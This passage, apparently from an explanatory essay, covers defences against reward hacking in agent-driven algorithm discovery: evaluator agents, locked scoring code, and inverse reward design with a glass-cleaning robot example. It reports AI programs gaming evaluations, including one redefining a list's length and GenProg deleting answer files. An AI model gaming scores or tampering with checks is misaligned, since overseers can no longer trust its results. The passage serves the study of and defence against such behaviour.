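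Several evaluators can catch more cheats than one. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a separate AI agent reads each successful program and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. This limits the damage even when the score is wrong, because a barred program can't take over the population. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve users who had an AI agent look for loopholes before a run began. The agent caught common loopholes, but new cheats still appeared often. For example, one program created a new kind of list and changed what its length meant.

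Evaluators with the same blind spot will miss the same cheat, as with ensembles of reward models. Evaluators also become less reliable as agents move away from the behaviour the evaluators were built to judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses updating evaluators along with the agents, but warns that the two can settle on a better-hidden form of cheating. It also cites evidence that evaluators trained only on an AI system's own judgements often fail, so designers still need human preference data from outside the system.

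Designers can at least prevent agents from changing the scoring code. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), AI agents that improve other agents' software may read test results but can't alter the scoring code or the test definitions. This prevents tampering like the deletion of GenProg's answer files. It wouldn't have helped Sims, because his creatures never touched the scoring code.

Finally, a program can treat the score as uncertain outside the situations it was written for, as in inverse reward design. Suppose designers gave cleaning robots one point per square metre in offices that contained no glass. The right penalty for touching glass is then unknown, and could be anything from zero to ten points. In a laboratory, one robot cleans 14 square metres and touches glass once, so its true score could be anywhere from 4 to 14. Another cleans 12 square metres and touches no glass, so it scores 12 whatever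 the penalty. The program can choose the second robot, or ask a person how much glass matters before it copies either.

The method needs a way to recognise that glass is new, and a program that is cautious about everything unfamiliar may ask so often that people stop paying attention. The method also assumes that the score was right in the situations the designers had in mind, so it wouldn't catch a reward for using bleach in ordinary offices.
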